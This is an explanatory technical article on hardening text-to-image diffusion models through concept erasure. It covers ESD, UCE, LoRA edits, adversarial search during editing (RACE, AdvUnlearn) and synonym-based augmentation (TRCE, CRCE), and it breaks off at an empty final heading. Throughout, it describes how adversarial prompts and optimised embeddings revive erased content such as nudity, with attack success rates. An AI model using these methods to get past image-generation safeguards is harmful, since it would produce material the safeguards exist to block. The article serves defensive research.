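# Adversarial optimisation and semantic augmentation for hardening generative models against harmful prompts

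## How a text-to-image model is edited to stop producing a concept

Concept erasure changes a trained image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept (the target concept), such as nudity or a particular person's likeness. The change, called the edit, alters a limited part of the model's weights (the network's learned numbers) and does not require retraining the model from scratch.

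An edit trained on one word often fails when a prompt describes the same concept in different words. Two techniques used during editing are meant to prevent this. Adversarial optimisation searches near the target concept for inputs that still produce it, so that the edit can block those too. Semantic augmentation adds synonyms, opposites and paraphrases to the training prompts.

The obvious alternatives to editing work poorly once a model's files are public. The first version of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, came with a filter for explicit images, but anyone with the code could switch it off. For version 2.0, the developers removed explicit images from the training data and retrained the model, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, still found exposed body parts in 417 of the images version 2.0 produced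 for 4,703 test prompts, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

### From prompt to picture

A text encoder splits a prompt, such as "a cyclist in front of the Eiffel Tower", into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Together these vectors are the text embedding. Stable Diffusion's text encoder is the text half of a network called CLIP, and in version 1 each vector has 768 numbers, according to a configuration file on Hugging Face. Prompts with related meanings tend to get similar embeddings, but the embeddings of two phrases for the same thing can be some distance apart.

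The picture starts as random noise. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced a design in which this noise fills a compressed version of the image, called the latent, instead of the pixels. A second network, the denoiser, takes in the noisy latent, the text embedding and the current step number, and predicts which part of the latent is noise. The program removes some of that noise and runs the denoiser again, often for a total of about 50 runs. A decoder then expands the cleaned latent into a full picture.

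To train the denoiser, developers add known noise to the latent of a captioned image and score the network on how well it predicts that noise. The loss is the average squared error:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $c$ is the text embedding, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the prediction of a denoiser with weights $\theta$. The average is over images, captions, steps and noise samples.

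The prompt influences the denoiser through its cross-attention layers. In each of these, a matrix $W_K$ turns every text vector into a "key" and a matrix $W_V$ turns it into a "value", while a third matrix makes a "query" from each region of the image. The layer computes

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ collect the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of a key. In words: each region's query is compared with every key, the softmax turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and the region receives the correspondingly weighted mixture of values. A region where the tower is taking shape might match the keys for "Eiffel" and "Tower" closely and so receive mostly their values. In Stable Diffusion, whatever the prompt contributes to the picture passes through $W_K$ and $W_V$, which makes these two matrices a natural place to intervene.

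### Erasing by negative guidance

The best-known erasure method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), comes from the same paper by Gandikota and colleagues. It reuses classifier-free guidance, a technique from ordinary image generation in which the program runs the denoiser twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it. The difference between the two predictions is roughly what the prompt adds, and the program multiplies it by a factor above 1 to make the image follow the prompt more closely.

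ESD turns the sign around and moves the calculation into training. The original model, with weights $\theta^*$, stays fixed, and a copy with weights $\theta$ learns. The copy first produces a partly denoised latent from the target prompt, say "Eiffel Tower". The original model then predicts the noise in that latent twice, with the prompt and without. From those two predictions ESD builds the value that the copy must learn to output when it receives the target prompt:

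$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\right]$$

The ESD loss is the squared distance between the two sides. Suppose that for one number in the latent the original model predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. The prompt's contribution is 0.3, so with $\eta = 1$ the training target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The copy learns to move away from the tower by as much as the original moved towards it, and a larger $\eta$ moves the target further in that direction.

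The edited model should generate an image $x$ with probability proportional to $P_{\theta^*}(x)/P_{\theta^*}(c|x)^\eta$, so an image becomes less likely the higher the probability the original model assigns to the concept $c$ given that image. Editing requires only the name of the concept, with no images. The ESD experiments used 1,000 small updates.

The effect of an edit depends on which weights it changes. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers and acts mainly when the prompt names the concept. This suits removing an artist's style while keeping similar styles. ESD-u changes the other layers of the denoiser and acts more broadly. "Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" recommends ESD-u for removing nudity, which a model can produce from prompts that never mention it.

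### Solving for the weights directly

ESD reaches its result by many small corrections. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, do without training altogether. Their method, UCE, treats $W_K$ and $W_V$ as ordinary matrices and asks for a replacement $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{c_i \in E}\lVert Wc_i - v_i^*\rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P}\lVert Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2$$

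The first sum covers the concepts to erase, $E$. Each gets a substitute output $v_i^*$, the old matrix's output for something harmless, such as "art" in place of an artist's name or an empty prompt in place of "nudity". The second sum covers a list $P$ of concepts whose outputs should stay the same. This is a least-squares problem, so a single matrix formula gives the exact answer (a "closed-form" edit) in under a minute. UCE offers narrower control than ESD because it adjusts only what two matrices output for a list of embeddings and so affects the picture indirectly, whereas ESD trains on the denoiser's prediction.

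Both methods date from 2023, and researchers still compare new methods with them. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) includes ESD-x and UCE among its baselines. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes an ESD loss adapted to flow-matching models, a newer family in which the network predicts a velocity instead of noise.

### Denoiser, text encoder or adapter

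ESD and UCE both edit the denoiser. A second option is to edit the text encoder so that it produces a different embedding, in which case the denoiser can stay unchanged. *SAGE* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) does this, and one advantage is that the edited encoder can be moved into other models that use the same encoder.

The third place is an adapter, a small add-on that customises a large model. The usual kind is a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed for language models. Instead of changing a large weight matrix $W_0$, the trainer leaves it fixed and learns a correction

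$$\Delta W = BA$$

in which $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with the rank $r$ far smaller than either $d$ or $k$. The customised layer uses $W_0 + BA$. Since $B$ starts out as all zeros, the model initially behaves exactly as before.

In the first block of Stable Diffusion's denoiser, $W_K$ turns a text vector of 768 numbers into a key of 320, so it holds 320 × 768 = 245,760 numbers. A LoRA of rank 4 needs 320 × 4 numbers for $B$ and 4 × 768 for $A$. That is 4,352 in total, less than 2% as many as $W_K$.

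LoRAs are easy to share because they are small. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAShield*, put a typical LoRA for an image model at about 100 MB, while a full model often exceeds 5 GB. People train LoRAs on their own portraits or artwork and upload them to sites such as Civitai, where a stranger can download one trained on somebody's face and prompt for whatever they like. LoRAShield therefore edits the uploaded LoRA itself. The earlier method MACE instead uses LoRAs to erase concepts from a base model, training one per concept and then fusing them, as *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes.

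### Measuring an erasure

An edit has to remove the target concept and leave everything else alone, and researchers measure the two separately.

The main measure of removal is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test prompts for which the edited model still produces the target concept, so a lower ASR is safer. A classifier, such as NudeNet for nudity, usually detects the concept, and its mistakes affect the ASR. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, define essentially the same ratio but call it the "erasure success rate", even though a lower value still means better erasure.

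The other half is retention, or how well the model still produces what nobody wanted to block. The two standard scores are usually computed on images generated from captions in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) passes generated and real images through an image-recognition network and compares the statistics of the resulting features. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike. The CLIP score measures how well each image matches its prompt by comparing CLIP's embeddings of the two, and higher is better. When Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to erase 100 artists, both scores worsened slightly, with FID rising from 14.49 to 15.09 and the CLIP score falling from 31.32 to 30.08. Erasing 500 artists badly damaged the model, giving an FID of 72.40 and a CLIP score of 21.06.

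CLIP scores are useful mainly for comparisons within one paper, because unedited Stable Diffusion scores 0.1592 on COCO captions in the ESD paper and 31.32 in the UCE paper. Both scores are also averages over ordinary scenes, so they may barely reflect harm to a concept close to the erased one. A more local check is how often a classifier still recognises other objects in the edited model's images. After ESD-u erased "French horn", recognition of nine other object classes fell from 75.8% to 49.4%.

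### Why the edit stays tied to its word

In the ESD loss, the latent $z_t$ and the step $t$ vary between updates, but $c$ is always the embedding of the chosen word or phrase. If that phrase is "Eiffel Tower", the loss contains no term for "the iron tower in Paris", so a model that minimises the loss perfectly could still do almost anything when given the paraphrase.

Weights are shared, of course, so some of the edit spills over. For a closed-form edit one can work out how much. Take a single target embedding $c$ and, in place of UCE's list of preserved concepts, a plain penalty of strength $\lambda$ on changing the matrix, as in TIME, an earlier method that UCE generalises. Rearranging the solution gives, for any other embedding $c'$,

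$$Wc' = W^{\text{old}}c' + \frac{c \cdot c'}{\lambda + \lVert c\rVert^2}\,\left(v^* - W^{\text{old}}c\right)$$

The bracket on the right is the correction the edit was designed to make for the target, and the fraction in front is the share of that correction applied to $c'$. With a small $\lambda$, the share is nearly 1 for the target itself, about one half for an embedding of equal length that points 60 degrees away, and zero for one at right angles. The edit therefore affects a paraphrase only to the extent that its embedding overlaps with the original word's, and half a correction may well leave a recognisable tower. Fine-tuning has no formula this simple because the denoiser is not linear, but its loss does not force the effect to extend to paraphrases either.

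Gandikota and colleagues tested this spillover by applying ESD-x to five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Famous Tower in Paris", and then asking for the tower by name. The original model drew the tower in 79 of 100 images, and the edited models drew it in 38 on average. They take this as evidence that the edit responds to meaning and does not overfit to particular words. That seems fair up to a point, but the edited models still drew the tower nearly half as often as the original. The reverse case, where the edit covers the usual name and the user supplies a paraphrase, matters more for safety, and for that they report only "similar results". Zhu and colleagues argue that repeatedly erasing a fixed word overfits the edit to that word. *CRCE* (2025) likewise criticises ESD for ignoring semantically related concepts. How closely an edit is tied to its word therefore depends on the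 concept and on which layers the edit changes.

An edited model's ASR can also vary widely with the kind of prompt, and a low ASR is easiest to achieve on direct prompts, which name the target concept. A reworded prompt asks for the concept in readable text through a synonym, paraphrase or indirect description, such as a person's name that strongly suggests nudity. An optimised prompt is produced by an algorithm that adjusts tokens or embeddings until the model generates the concept again, and it often looks like gibberish. Some of these algorithms need access to the edited denoiser, while others need only a text encoder. Chen and colleagues use "generalisation" for resistance to related prompts that the edit has not seen, and "robustness" for resistance to dedicated attacks.

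## Searching for adversarial prompts while the model is being edited

Adversarial search finds embeddings near the target that still make the model generate the concept, and extends the edit to cover them. The idea comes from adversarial training, a defence in image classification in which developers generate inputs that fool a classifier and then train the classifier on them.

### Two alternating steps

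Training alternates between finding a harmful shift $\delta$ to add to the target concept's embedding $c$ and editing the model's weights. The search radius $\gamma$ is the shift's maximum length.

During the search, the weights $\theta$ stay fixed. The program looks for a shift that makes the edited model predict what the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, predicts for the target concept. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, measure the match with this loss:

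$$L_{\text{search}}(\theta,\delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c+\delta, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

When the loss is small, the edited model given $c+\delta$ removes nearly the same noise as the original model given $c$, and the concept reappears in the picture.

During the edit, the shift stays fixed and the weights change. If ESD is the erasure method, the loss is the same squared distance as before, except that the edited model now receives the shifted embedding:

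$$L_{\text{erase}}(\theta,\delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c+\delta, t) - y\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $y$ is ESD's training target, which still uses the unshifted $c$.

Together the two steps form a two-level objective:

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{erase}}(\theta,\delta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \gamma} L_{\text{search}}(\theta,\delta)$$

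The best shift depends on the current weights, so the program has to search again after the weights change.

In the ESD example from the previous section, the original model predicted 0.5 with the prompt and the training target was −0.1. If the edited model now outputs −0.1 at $c$, but the search finds a shifted embedding at which it outputs 0.45, the search loss there is only (0.45 − 0.5)² = 0.0025, while the erasure loss is (0.45 + 0.1)² = 0.3025. The next weight update pulls the output at the shifted embedding down towards −0.1.

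Adversarial training for classifiers normally uses a single loss, which the search maximises and the training minimises:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\gamma} L(\theta,\delta)$$

The two-level objective reduces to this min-max form when the search loss is the negative of the erasure loss. That search loss would be a poor choice for concept erasure. The original model predicts 0.5 for the concept, but a search that maximises the distance from −0.1 might settle on a shift where the model outputs 0.9, which may produce a meaningless picture. A separate search loss keeps the search focused on embeddings that bring the concept back.

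### Projected gradient descent

In pseudocode, the loop looks like this:

```
keep a frozen copy of the original weights, θ*
for each training iteration:
    choose a denoising step t
    generate a noisy latent z_t of the target concept
    δ ← random shift within radius γ

    repeat K times:                        # search: θ fixed
        g ← gradient of L_search with respect to δ
        δ ← δ − α · sign(g)
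        δ ← nearest shift within radius γ

    θ ← θ − β · gradient of L_erase        # edit: δ fixed
             with respect to θ
```

The inner loop is projected gradient descent. The gradient $g$ shows whether raising each number in the shift would raise or lower the search loss. The program moves every number by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss. If the shift is then longer than the radius allows, the program projects it, which means replacing it with the nearest shift within the radius.

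Here is one search step in two dimensions, with made-up numbers. The target embedding is (1, 0), the radius is 0.3 and the search starts with no shift. The search loss falls fastest along (0, 1). A step of size 0.4 in that direction gives (1, 0.4), which is outside the radius, so the projection moves it back to (1, 0.3). The edit then trains at that point.

The effect of this extra point is clearest when the edited component is a single matrix $W$, as in UCE. An edit at (1, 0) alone can leave the matrix's response to the direction (0, 1) unchanged. If the edit must produce the same harmless output at both (1, 0) and (1, 0.3), then $W$ must map their difference, (0, 0.3), to zero. An attacker can then no longer change the output by moving the embedding in that direction, but the edit also changes the output for every harmless concept whose embedding has a component in that direction.

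The radius, the step size and the number of steps have to be chosen together. *R.A.C.E* (Kim, Min and Yang, 2024) uses a radius of 0.1, a step size of 0.025 and 10 steps per search. The radius applies to each number in the embedding separately, so each can move up to 0.1 above or below its starting value, and eight steps are enough to cross that whole range. This limit is looser than it may seem, because a shift of 0.1 in all 768 numbers of one token's vector has a Euclidean length of 0.1 × √768, or about 2.8.

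### RACE: searching at one denoising step

RACE was mainly an attempt to make the search fast enough to run in every training iteration. Attacks on finished models are usually too slow for this because they optimise over many denoising steps.

The shortcut relies on the fact that a denoiser can also classify pictures. Add noise to a picture of a church, have the denoiser predict the noise under several captions, and the caption with the smallest error is probably the right one. Earlier researchers had found that this comparison can work at a single denoising step. Kim and colleagues therefore search at a single step too, for the shift that minimises

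$$\lVert n - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c+\delta, t)\rVert^2$$

where $n$ is the noise itself, in place of the original model's prediction. The result is an embedding that the edited denoiser treats as a good caption for a picture of the erased concept.

The first test used a model from which ESD had erased nudity, with 142 test prompts and denoising steps spaced 100 apart between 1 and 1,000. A shift found at one step was enough to bring nudity back when it was applied to the remaining steps. The success rate depended on the chosen step and tended to rise beyond step 500.

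The full method starts from a model already edited with ESD and trains it for another 3,000 iterations on styles and explicit concepts, or 2,000 on objects, using a random denoising step each time. Only the trainable model receives the shifted embedding, while the frozen model still receives $c$. When Kim and colleagues also used the shifted embedding in the frozen model's terms, the ASR on ordinary nudity prompts rose from 5% to 8%, and FID rose from 25.16 to 33.12. This may be because the frozen model's predictions define the direction away from the concept, and a shifted embedding makes that direction less accurate.

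The main test was UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that uses the edited denoiser's gradients to find tokens that make it generate the erased concept again. RACE started from an ESD model and lowered the attack success rate for nudity from 80% to 47%, and from 14% to 5% on ordinary prompts. Some of the gain over ESD could come from RACE's thousands of extra iterations rather than from the search.

### AdvUnlearn: editing the text encoder

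Zhang and colleagues also began with the denoiser. Their method, AdvUnlearn, runs a longer search of 30 steps before each of its 1,000 weight updates. Alone, this lowered the nudity ASR from 73.24% to 43.48% but badly damaged ordinary pictures. Adding a training term to protect ordinary prompts repaired most of the damage but raised the ASR to 64.79%.

When Zhang and colleagues kept the same protective term but edited the text encoder instead, the ASR fell to 21.13%. The text encoder has fewer weights than the denoiser, and earlier research had found that much of what determines a picture's content is concentrated in it. Moving the edited encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to version 1.5 reduced the newer model's ASR from 95.74% to 16.20%. In DreamShaper, a more heavily customised model, the ASR dropped only from 90.14% to 61.27%.

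When the text encoder is being edited, the search should change the encoder's input. RACE shifts the text embedding, which is the encoder's output, so the shift would bypass any edit to the encoder. AdvUnlearn instead searches over token embeddings, the vectors that go into the encoder. It places an extra vector in front of the concept's own tokens, starts it at a random value and adjusts it in steps of size 0.001. This version limits how many tokens the search may alter more than how far it may move.

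Zhang and colleagues compared this prefix with two other ways of changing the prompt. The prefix gave an ASR of 21.13%, while replacing the concept's embedding outright gave 36.63%. Adding a shift to the embedding, the plain form $c+\delta$, was the least effective in their setting, at 45.07%. Using one search step instead of 30 raised the prefix's ASR to 28.87%.

The number of encoder layers that need editing depends on the concept. Editing the first layer was enough for objects and artistic styles. For nudity, robustness kept improving as Zhang and colleagues edited more layers, perhaps because many prompts can lead to a nude picture.

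The table shows the ASR under UnlearnDiffAtk for concepts in both papers. The starting values differ because the two groups ran ESD separately.

| Target concept | ESD, in the RACE tests | RACE | ESD, in the AdvUnlearn tests | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nudity | 80% | 47% | 73.24% | 21.13% |
| Van Gogh's style | 36% | 4% | 36% | 2% |
| Church | 68% | 38% | 60% | 6% |
| Parachute | 60% | 38% | 58% | 14% |

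It is harder to tell how much the search contributes to AdvUnlearn's success. Zhang and colleagues also applied plain ESD to the text encoder, without the search, and got an ASR of 3.52%. But that model was close to useless, with an FID of 59.10 compared with 16.70 for the original, and a model that generates poor images will also generate poor images of the target concept. Their main tables do not include a text encoder edited with the protective term but without the search, which would be the informative comparison. The difference between one search step and 30 suggests that the search contributes something, but the much larger difference between editing the denoiser and editing the text encoder suggests that the choice of component contributes more.

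### What later comparisons found

*Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods directly. For nudity, the average ASR over ordinary prompts and three attacks was 48.77% for ESD, 30.18% for RACE and 16.38% for AdvUnlearn. Some of these values come from the paper's own runs and others from the original papers, so small differences mean little, but the ranking agrees with the 2024 results. For Van Gogh's style, RACE and AdvUnlearn were almost equal, at 1.00% and 1.50%, compared with 19.50% for ESD.

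Yin and colleagues also examined the quality of the searches. The exact search loss is an average over all denoising steps and noise samples, which is too slow to compute every time. AdvUnlearn estimates it from one fresh sample at each search step, while RACE draws one sample at the start and uses it for the entire search. They compared both schemes with one that averages ten samples at each step. They ran the comparison on three ESD models, one each for Van Gogh's style, nudity and churches, whose training they had stopped early.

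Yin and colleagues ran each scheme for ten search steps and generated 100 images from the embeddings it found. The CLIP score between those images and the target concept averaged 26.22 for the careful search, 24.97 for AdvUnlearn's scheme and 23.79 for RACE's. For nudity the gap was wider, at 26.16, 23.35 and 22.64. Searches that use less compute therefore find embeddings that represent the concept less well, and the model is trained on those weaker examples during editing. The test may understate how well AdvUnlearn's search performs, because it normally takes 30 steps.

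Adversarial search during editing does not guarantee a robust model. RECE, which Kim and Qi describe as a closed-form edit combined with adversarial fine-tuning, calculates its adversarial embeddings with a formula rather than iteratively. In Yin and colleagues' tests, its average ASR for Van Gogh's style was 40.50%, about twice that of plain ESD.

Searching for attack prompts is not always necessary. In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested ten earlier methods on three fixed collections of attack prompts for nudity. AdvUnlearn's average ASR was 1.38%, compared with 32.62% for ESD and 92.58% for unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their own method, also called TEA, reached 1.14% without searching for attack prompts. It trains a small network to distinguish the text encoder's outputs for paired prompts, one explicit and the other harmless but otherwise similar. At the same time, it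 edits the encoder until the network can no longer distinguish them.

The difference between 1.14% and 1.38% is too small to support a strong conclusion. But TEA also had the lowest ASR of the compared methods in the harder test, where the attacker had full access to the edited model. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, a newer model to which most of the older training-based methods do not apply, TEA reduced the average ASR from 42.79% to 7.49%.

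Farashah and colleagues conclude that edits to the text encoder resist attacks better, but their results support this only partly. Safe-CLIP, which also edits the text encoder, still had an average ASR of 55.96%, while GLoCE, which adds modules to the denoiser, reached 3.10%. GLoCE did much worse against an attacker with full access, so which component is edited seems to matter, but the training method clearly matters too.

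### Embeddings or real tokens

RACE and AdvUnlearn both search the continuous space of embeddings, where any number can change by any amount, so the program can follow the gradient directly. But a person typing into an ordinary image service can only combine tokens from a fixed vocabulary, with no intermediate values between them.

Algorithms that search for real tokens get around this in two main ways. Some use a genetic algorithm, which varies and recombines candidate prompts and keeps those that score best. Others search the continuous space first and then replace each vector with a nearby real token. This replacement can lose some of the search's gains, since even the nearest token may be fairly far from the vector.

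Continuous search is simpler and takes less compute. It also covers more in principle, because every real token has its own vector in the same space. In practice, a short search explores only a small part of that space.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, AdvUnlearn resisted attacks that use real tokens better than it resisted CCE, which learns a new token vector from several pictures of the erased concept. PEZ, PH2P and UnlearnDiffAtk, which all produce prompts made of real tokens, revived nudity in 3.52%, 5.63% and 21.13% of cases respectively, while CCE succeeded in 39.44%. For Van Gogh's style, the attack success rate was 2% under UnlearnDiffAtk and 28% under CCE, and for churches it was 6% and 36%.

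AdvUnlearn's continuous search thus prepared the model fairly well for attacks with real tokens, but much less well for CCE, a stronger continuous attack. A hosted service that accepts only text is not exposed to CCE, but anyone who has downloaded the model's files can feed in any vectors. S-GRACE, a newer method from Yin and colleagues, is still vulnerable to CCE.

### Where the search falls short

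The search covers a neighbourhood in embedding space, but words with the same meaning can lie outside its radius. The edit never trains on those synonyms.

The problem is worse when the chosen keyword describes the unwanted pictures badly. RACE lowered the ASR for violence only from 79% to 68%, and for illegal acts from 85% to 80%. Kim and colleagues suspected that the keywords were the cause, so they measured how closely each one matched the harmful pictures that an unedited model produced from the test prompts. The CLIP score was 0.658 for "nudity", 0.533 for "violence" and 0.526 for "illegal act". Three concepts are too few to establish a pattern, but the explanation makes sense. "Illegal act" could refer to drug dealing or burglary, which look nothing alike, and a search around that phrase may miss both.

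A weak search also creates false assurance. If the search finds no harmful shift, the edit may have removed the concept from the neighbourhood, or the search may have missed it, and these cases are indistinguishable from the search result. If the search missed the concept, the edit trains on an uninformative shift and the harmful embedding stays usable.

Tests of the finished model have the same weakness. P4D, an attack that minimises the same kind of loss as AdvUnlearn's search, had an ASR of 19.72% when Zhang and colleagues ran it against a model edited with AdvUnlearn. Farashah and colleagues found an ASR of 1.10% for the same method using a fixed collection of P4D prompts. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the prompts differed and the nudity detector's settings may have too, but a gap this large is unsurprising because fixed prompts cannot adapt to a particular model's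 remaining weaknesses. The 1.10% is therefore weak evidence of how well the method resists an attacker who can optimise against the edited model.

Searching within a larger radius finds more of these weaknesses. With ten search steps, Kim and colleagues' search brought back churches in 70% of cases at a radius of 0.05, 86% at 0.1 and 90% at 0.2. Doubling the number of steps at a radius of 0.1 did not help: the success rate was 82%. They kept the radius at 0.1 because they expected a larger one to reduce image quality.

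Even at a radius of 0.1, RACE affected pictures of other objects more than ESD did. A classifier recognised the other objects in 57% of pictures after ESD erased parachutes, and in 41% after RACE did. The figure fell from 45% to 35% for golf balls, and from 57% to 53% for churches. Kim and colleagues think this is probably because RACE erases a whole neighbourhood, which may contain parts of other concepts. They did not repeat this test at other radii, so the extra training could also have contributed.

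Tuning the radius cannot separate a synonym from a harmless concept that lies closer to the target word, because any radius large enough to include the synonym also includes the harmless concept.

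## Adding synonyms, opposites and paraphrases to the training prompts

*CRCE* lists distances in CLIP's embedding space of 0.42 between "dog" and "cat" and 0.54 between "dog" and "guide dog", so any search radius around "dog" that includes "guide dog" also includes "cat". Semantic augmentation avoids this problem by choosing extra training prompts for their meaning. A person or a language model lists "guide dog" as something to block and "cat" as something to keep, and the edit trains on both, regardless of where their embeddings lie.

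Synonyms have been a known problem for concept erasure almost from the start. *Receler* (2023) checked whether a model edited to erase "airplane" would still draw one when the prompt used "jet". *VisualErase* (2026) lists editing additional textual associations and training against adversarial prompts among the ways later methods improved on early ones.

### The procedure

1. Choose the target concept and decide what counts as an instance of it. For "church", does a ruined abbey count?
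2. Generate variants, such as "chapel", "cathedral" or "a stone building with a steeple and an altar".
3. Discard variants that have drifted in meaning, such as "religion".
4. Run the remaining variants through the text encoder to get their embeddings.
5. Put these embeddings into the erasure loss, each with a harmless output to aim for. Most methods also add prompts whose output should stay the same.

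The third step is harder than it looks. The filter that needs the least compute compares embeddings and keeps only variants close to the original word, but it has the same problem with distances as before. For example, a cut-off of 0.5 would accept "cat" as a variant of "dog" and reject "guide dog".

A better check is to generate pictures from each variant with the unedited model and see what they show. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports such a test for everyday objects. When the prompt used a synonym, such as "trash truck" for "garbage truck", a classifier's top prediction was the original class in only 58.5% of pictures. The classifier probably caused some of the misses, because the original class was often among its top five predictions. But some synonyms evidently produce pictures of other things, and training on those synonyms erases something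 other than the target.

### Where the variants come from

Sentence templates are the simplest source of additional prompts. They put the same word in different contexts, such as "a photo of a church" and "a painting of a church at night", but they don't include synonyms. A synonym list provides those without any context.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TRCE*, combined the two. They had GPT-4o list 20 synonyms for "sexual" and placed each in 15 templates, which made 300 prompts. Every unsafe prompt also had a counterpart containing an opposite, such as "a person wearing clothes" for nudity. A closed-form edit like UCE's then makes the cross-attention matrices respond to the unsafe prompt as they used to respond to its counterpart. The opposite gives the edit a sensible picture to aim for and keeps the rest of the scene. (LoRAShield also uses synonyms and antonyms.)

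TRCE's experiments include the best available test of the effect of variety alone. Chen and colleagues changed the number of synonyms and normalised the loss so that a longer list would not automatically make the edit stronger. In the table, the user prompts come from I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. The attack figure is an average over four collections. FID here compares the edited model's pictures with the unedited model's.

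| Synonyms | ASR, user prompts | ASR, attack prompts | FID |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 19.87% | 57.38% | 10.90 |
| 5 | 14.61% | 30.87% | 11.17 |
| 10 | 10.85% | 21.72% | 11.58 |
| 20 | 5.05% | 9.79% | 11.94 |
| 50 | 5.80% | 7.46% | 12.74 |

Increasing the number of synonyms from one to 20 cut the attack success rate (ASR) by more than four fifths, and adding more brought little further reduction. Templates followed a similar pattern, with the ASR on attack prompts falling from 50.91% with one template to 9.79% with 15, then staying at 9.82% with 30. Chen and colleagues conclude that a suitable amount of augmentation improves both erasure and retention, but their figures support only the claim about erasure, since FID worsened with every increase.

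Besides using varied prompts, the edit has to target the right part of the embedding. CLIP adds an end-of-text token to every prompt, and its vector summarises the whole sentence. Editing the response to that vector gave the 9.79% above, while editing the response to the keyword's own vectors gave 53.09%, about as bad as using a single synonym.

A language model can also write paraphrases that avoid the usual name. CRCE prompts one for synonyms and other expressions that bring the same thing to mind, so the variants for a cartoon character include descriptions of who created it. The language model also gives each variant a confidence rating and lists similar concepts that the generative model should keep.

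The last source is matched pairs, in which an unsafe prompt and a safe one describe nearly the same scene. If two prompts differ only in the mention of a church, the training signal should come from the church and not from the weather or the people in the picture. CGCE and PromptSafe, described below, both use matched pairs.

### Average loss or worst-case loss

Suppose there are $N$ variants with embeddings $c_1, \dots, c_N$, and $\ell(\theta, c_i)$ is the erasure loss for one of them. The usual choice is to minimise the average:

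$$L_{\text{avg}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta, c_i)$$

The alternative is to minimise the loss on whichever variant is currently blocked least well:

$$L_{\text{worst}}(\theta) = \max_{1 \le i \le N} \ell(\theta, c_i)$$

For example, one candidate edit might have losses of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.60 on four variants of a prompt, and another might have 0.20 on all four. The first edit has the lower average loss (0.16 against 0.20), although it leaves one wording almost untouched, and the second has the lower worst-case loss (0.20 against 0.60). For safety the worst case seems more relevant, because a user who wants the blocked content can try several wordings and needs only one that works.

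Even so, TRCE, CRCE and PromptSafe all use sums or averages. One likely reason is that the list of variants can contain mistakes. If the variants of "dog" wrongly include "cat" while another part of the loss protects cats, the erasure loss for "cat" will stay high, and worst-case training will keep selecting it. An average over 20 variants gives it one twentieth of the weight. Worst-case training is also slower, since the program has to evaluate every variant before each update, whereas it can estimate an average from a few random ones.

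For each update, CRCE draws five variants at random and averages their losses, weighting each by the language model's certainty, from 0.2 for "very low" to 1.0 for "very high". A similar term penalises changes to three concepts from the list of those to keep.

Neither formula covers wordings missing from the list. The worst case here is the worst of $N$ known prompts, while adversarial search looks for the worst point in a whole neighbourhood.

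### A second centre

In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the target was at (1, 0) and the search radius was 0.3. Put a synonym at (0.5, 0.8). Its distance from the target is

$$\sqrt{(1-0.5)^2 + (0-0.8)^2} = \sqrt{0.89} \approx 0.94$$

which is more than three times the radius, so a search around the target never reaches it. Adding the synonym to the training prompts creates a second centre, and a search of radius 0.3 around each centre now covers two separate regions. There is no need to cover everything in between.

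An indirect description of the same concept might lie at (−0.2, 0.9). That is 0.71 from the synonym and 1.50 from the target, so both searches would miss it. A third search centred there would cover it, but someone would have to think of that description first.

CRCE's experiments show how much the choice of centres matters in a real model. They compare a version of the method that trains on random points in a sphere around the target with one that trains on a language model's variants, using the same form of loss. When tested on object synonyms that neither version had trained on, the sphere version still drew the erased object in 62.40% of pictures, compared with 26.31% for the language-model version. The unedited model drew it in 91.60%, and ESD-x, which trains on only the one word, drew it in 39.92%. The sphere version kept other objects slightly better (84.84% recognised, against 79.56%).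 Random points are a much weaker attack than an optimised search, so the result is evidence against relying on distance, but not against adversarial search itself.

### T2VUnlearning: detailed scenes for video models

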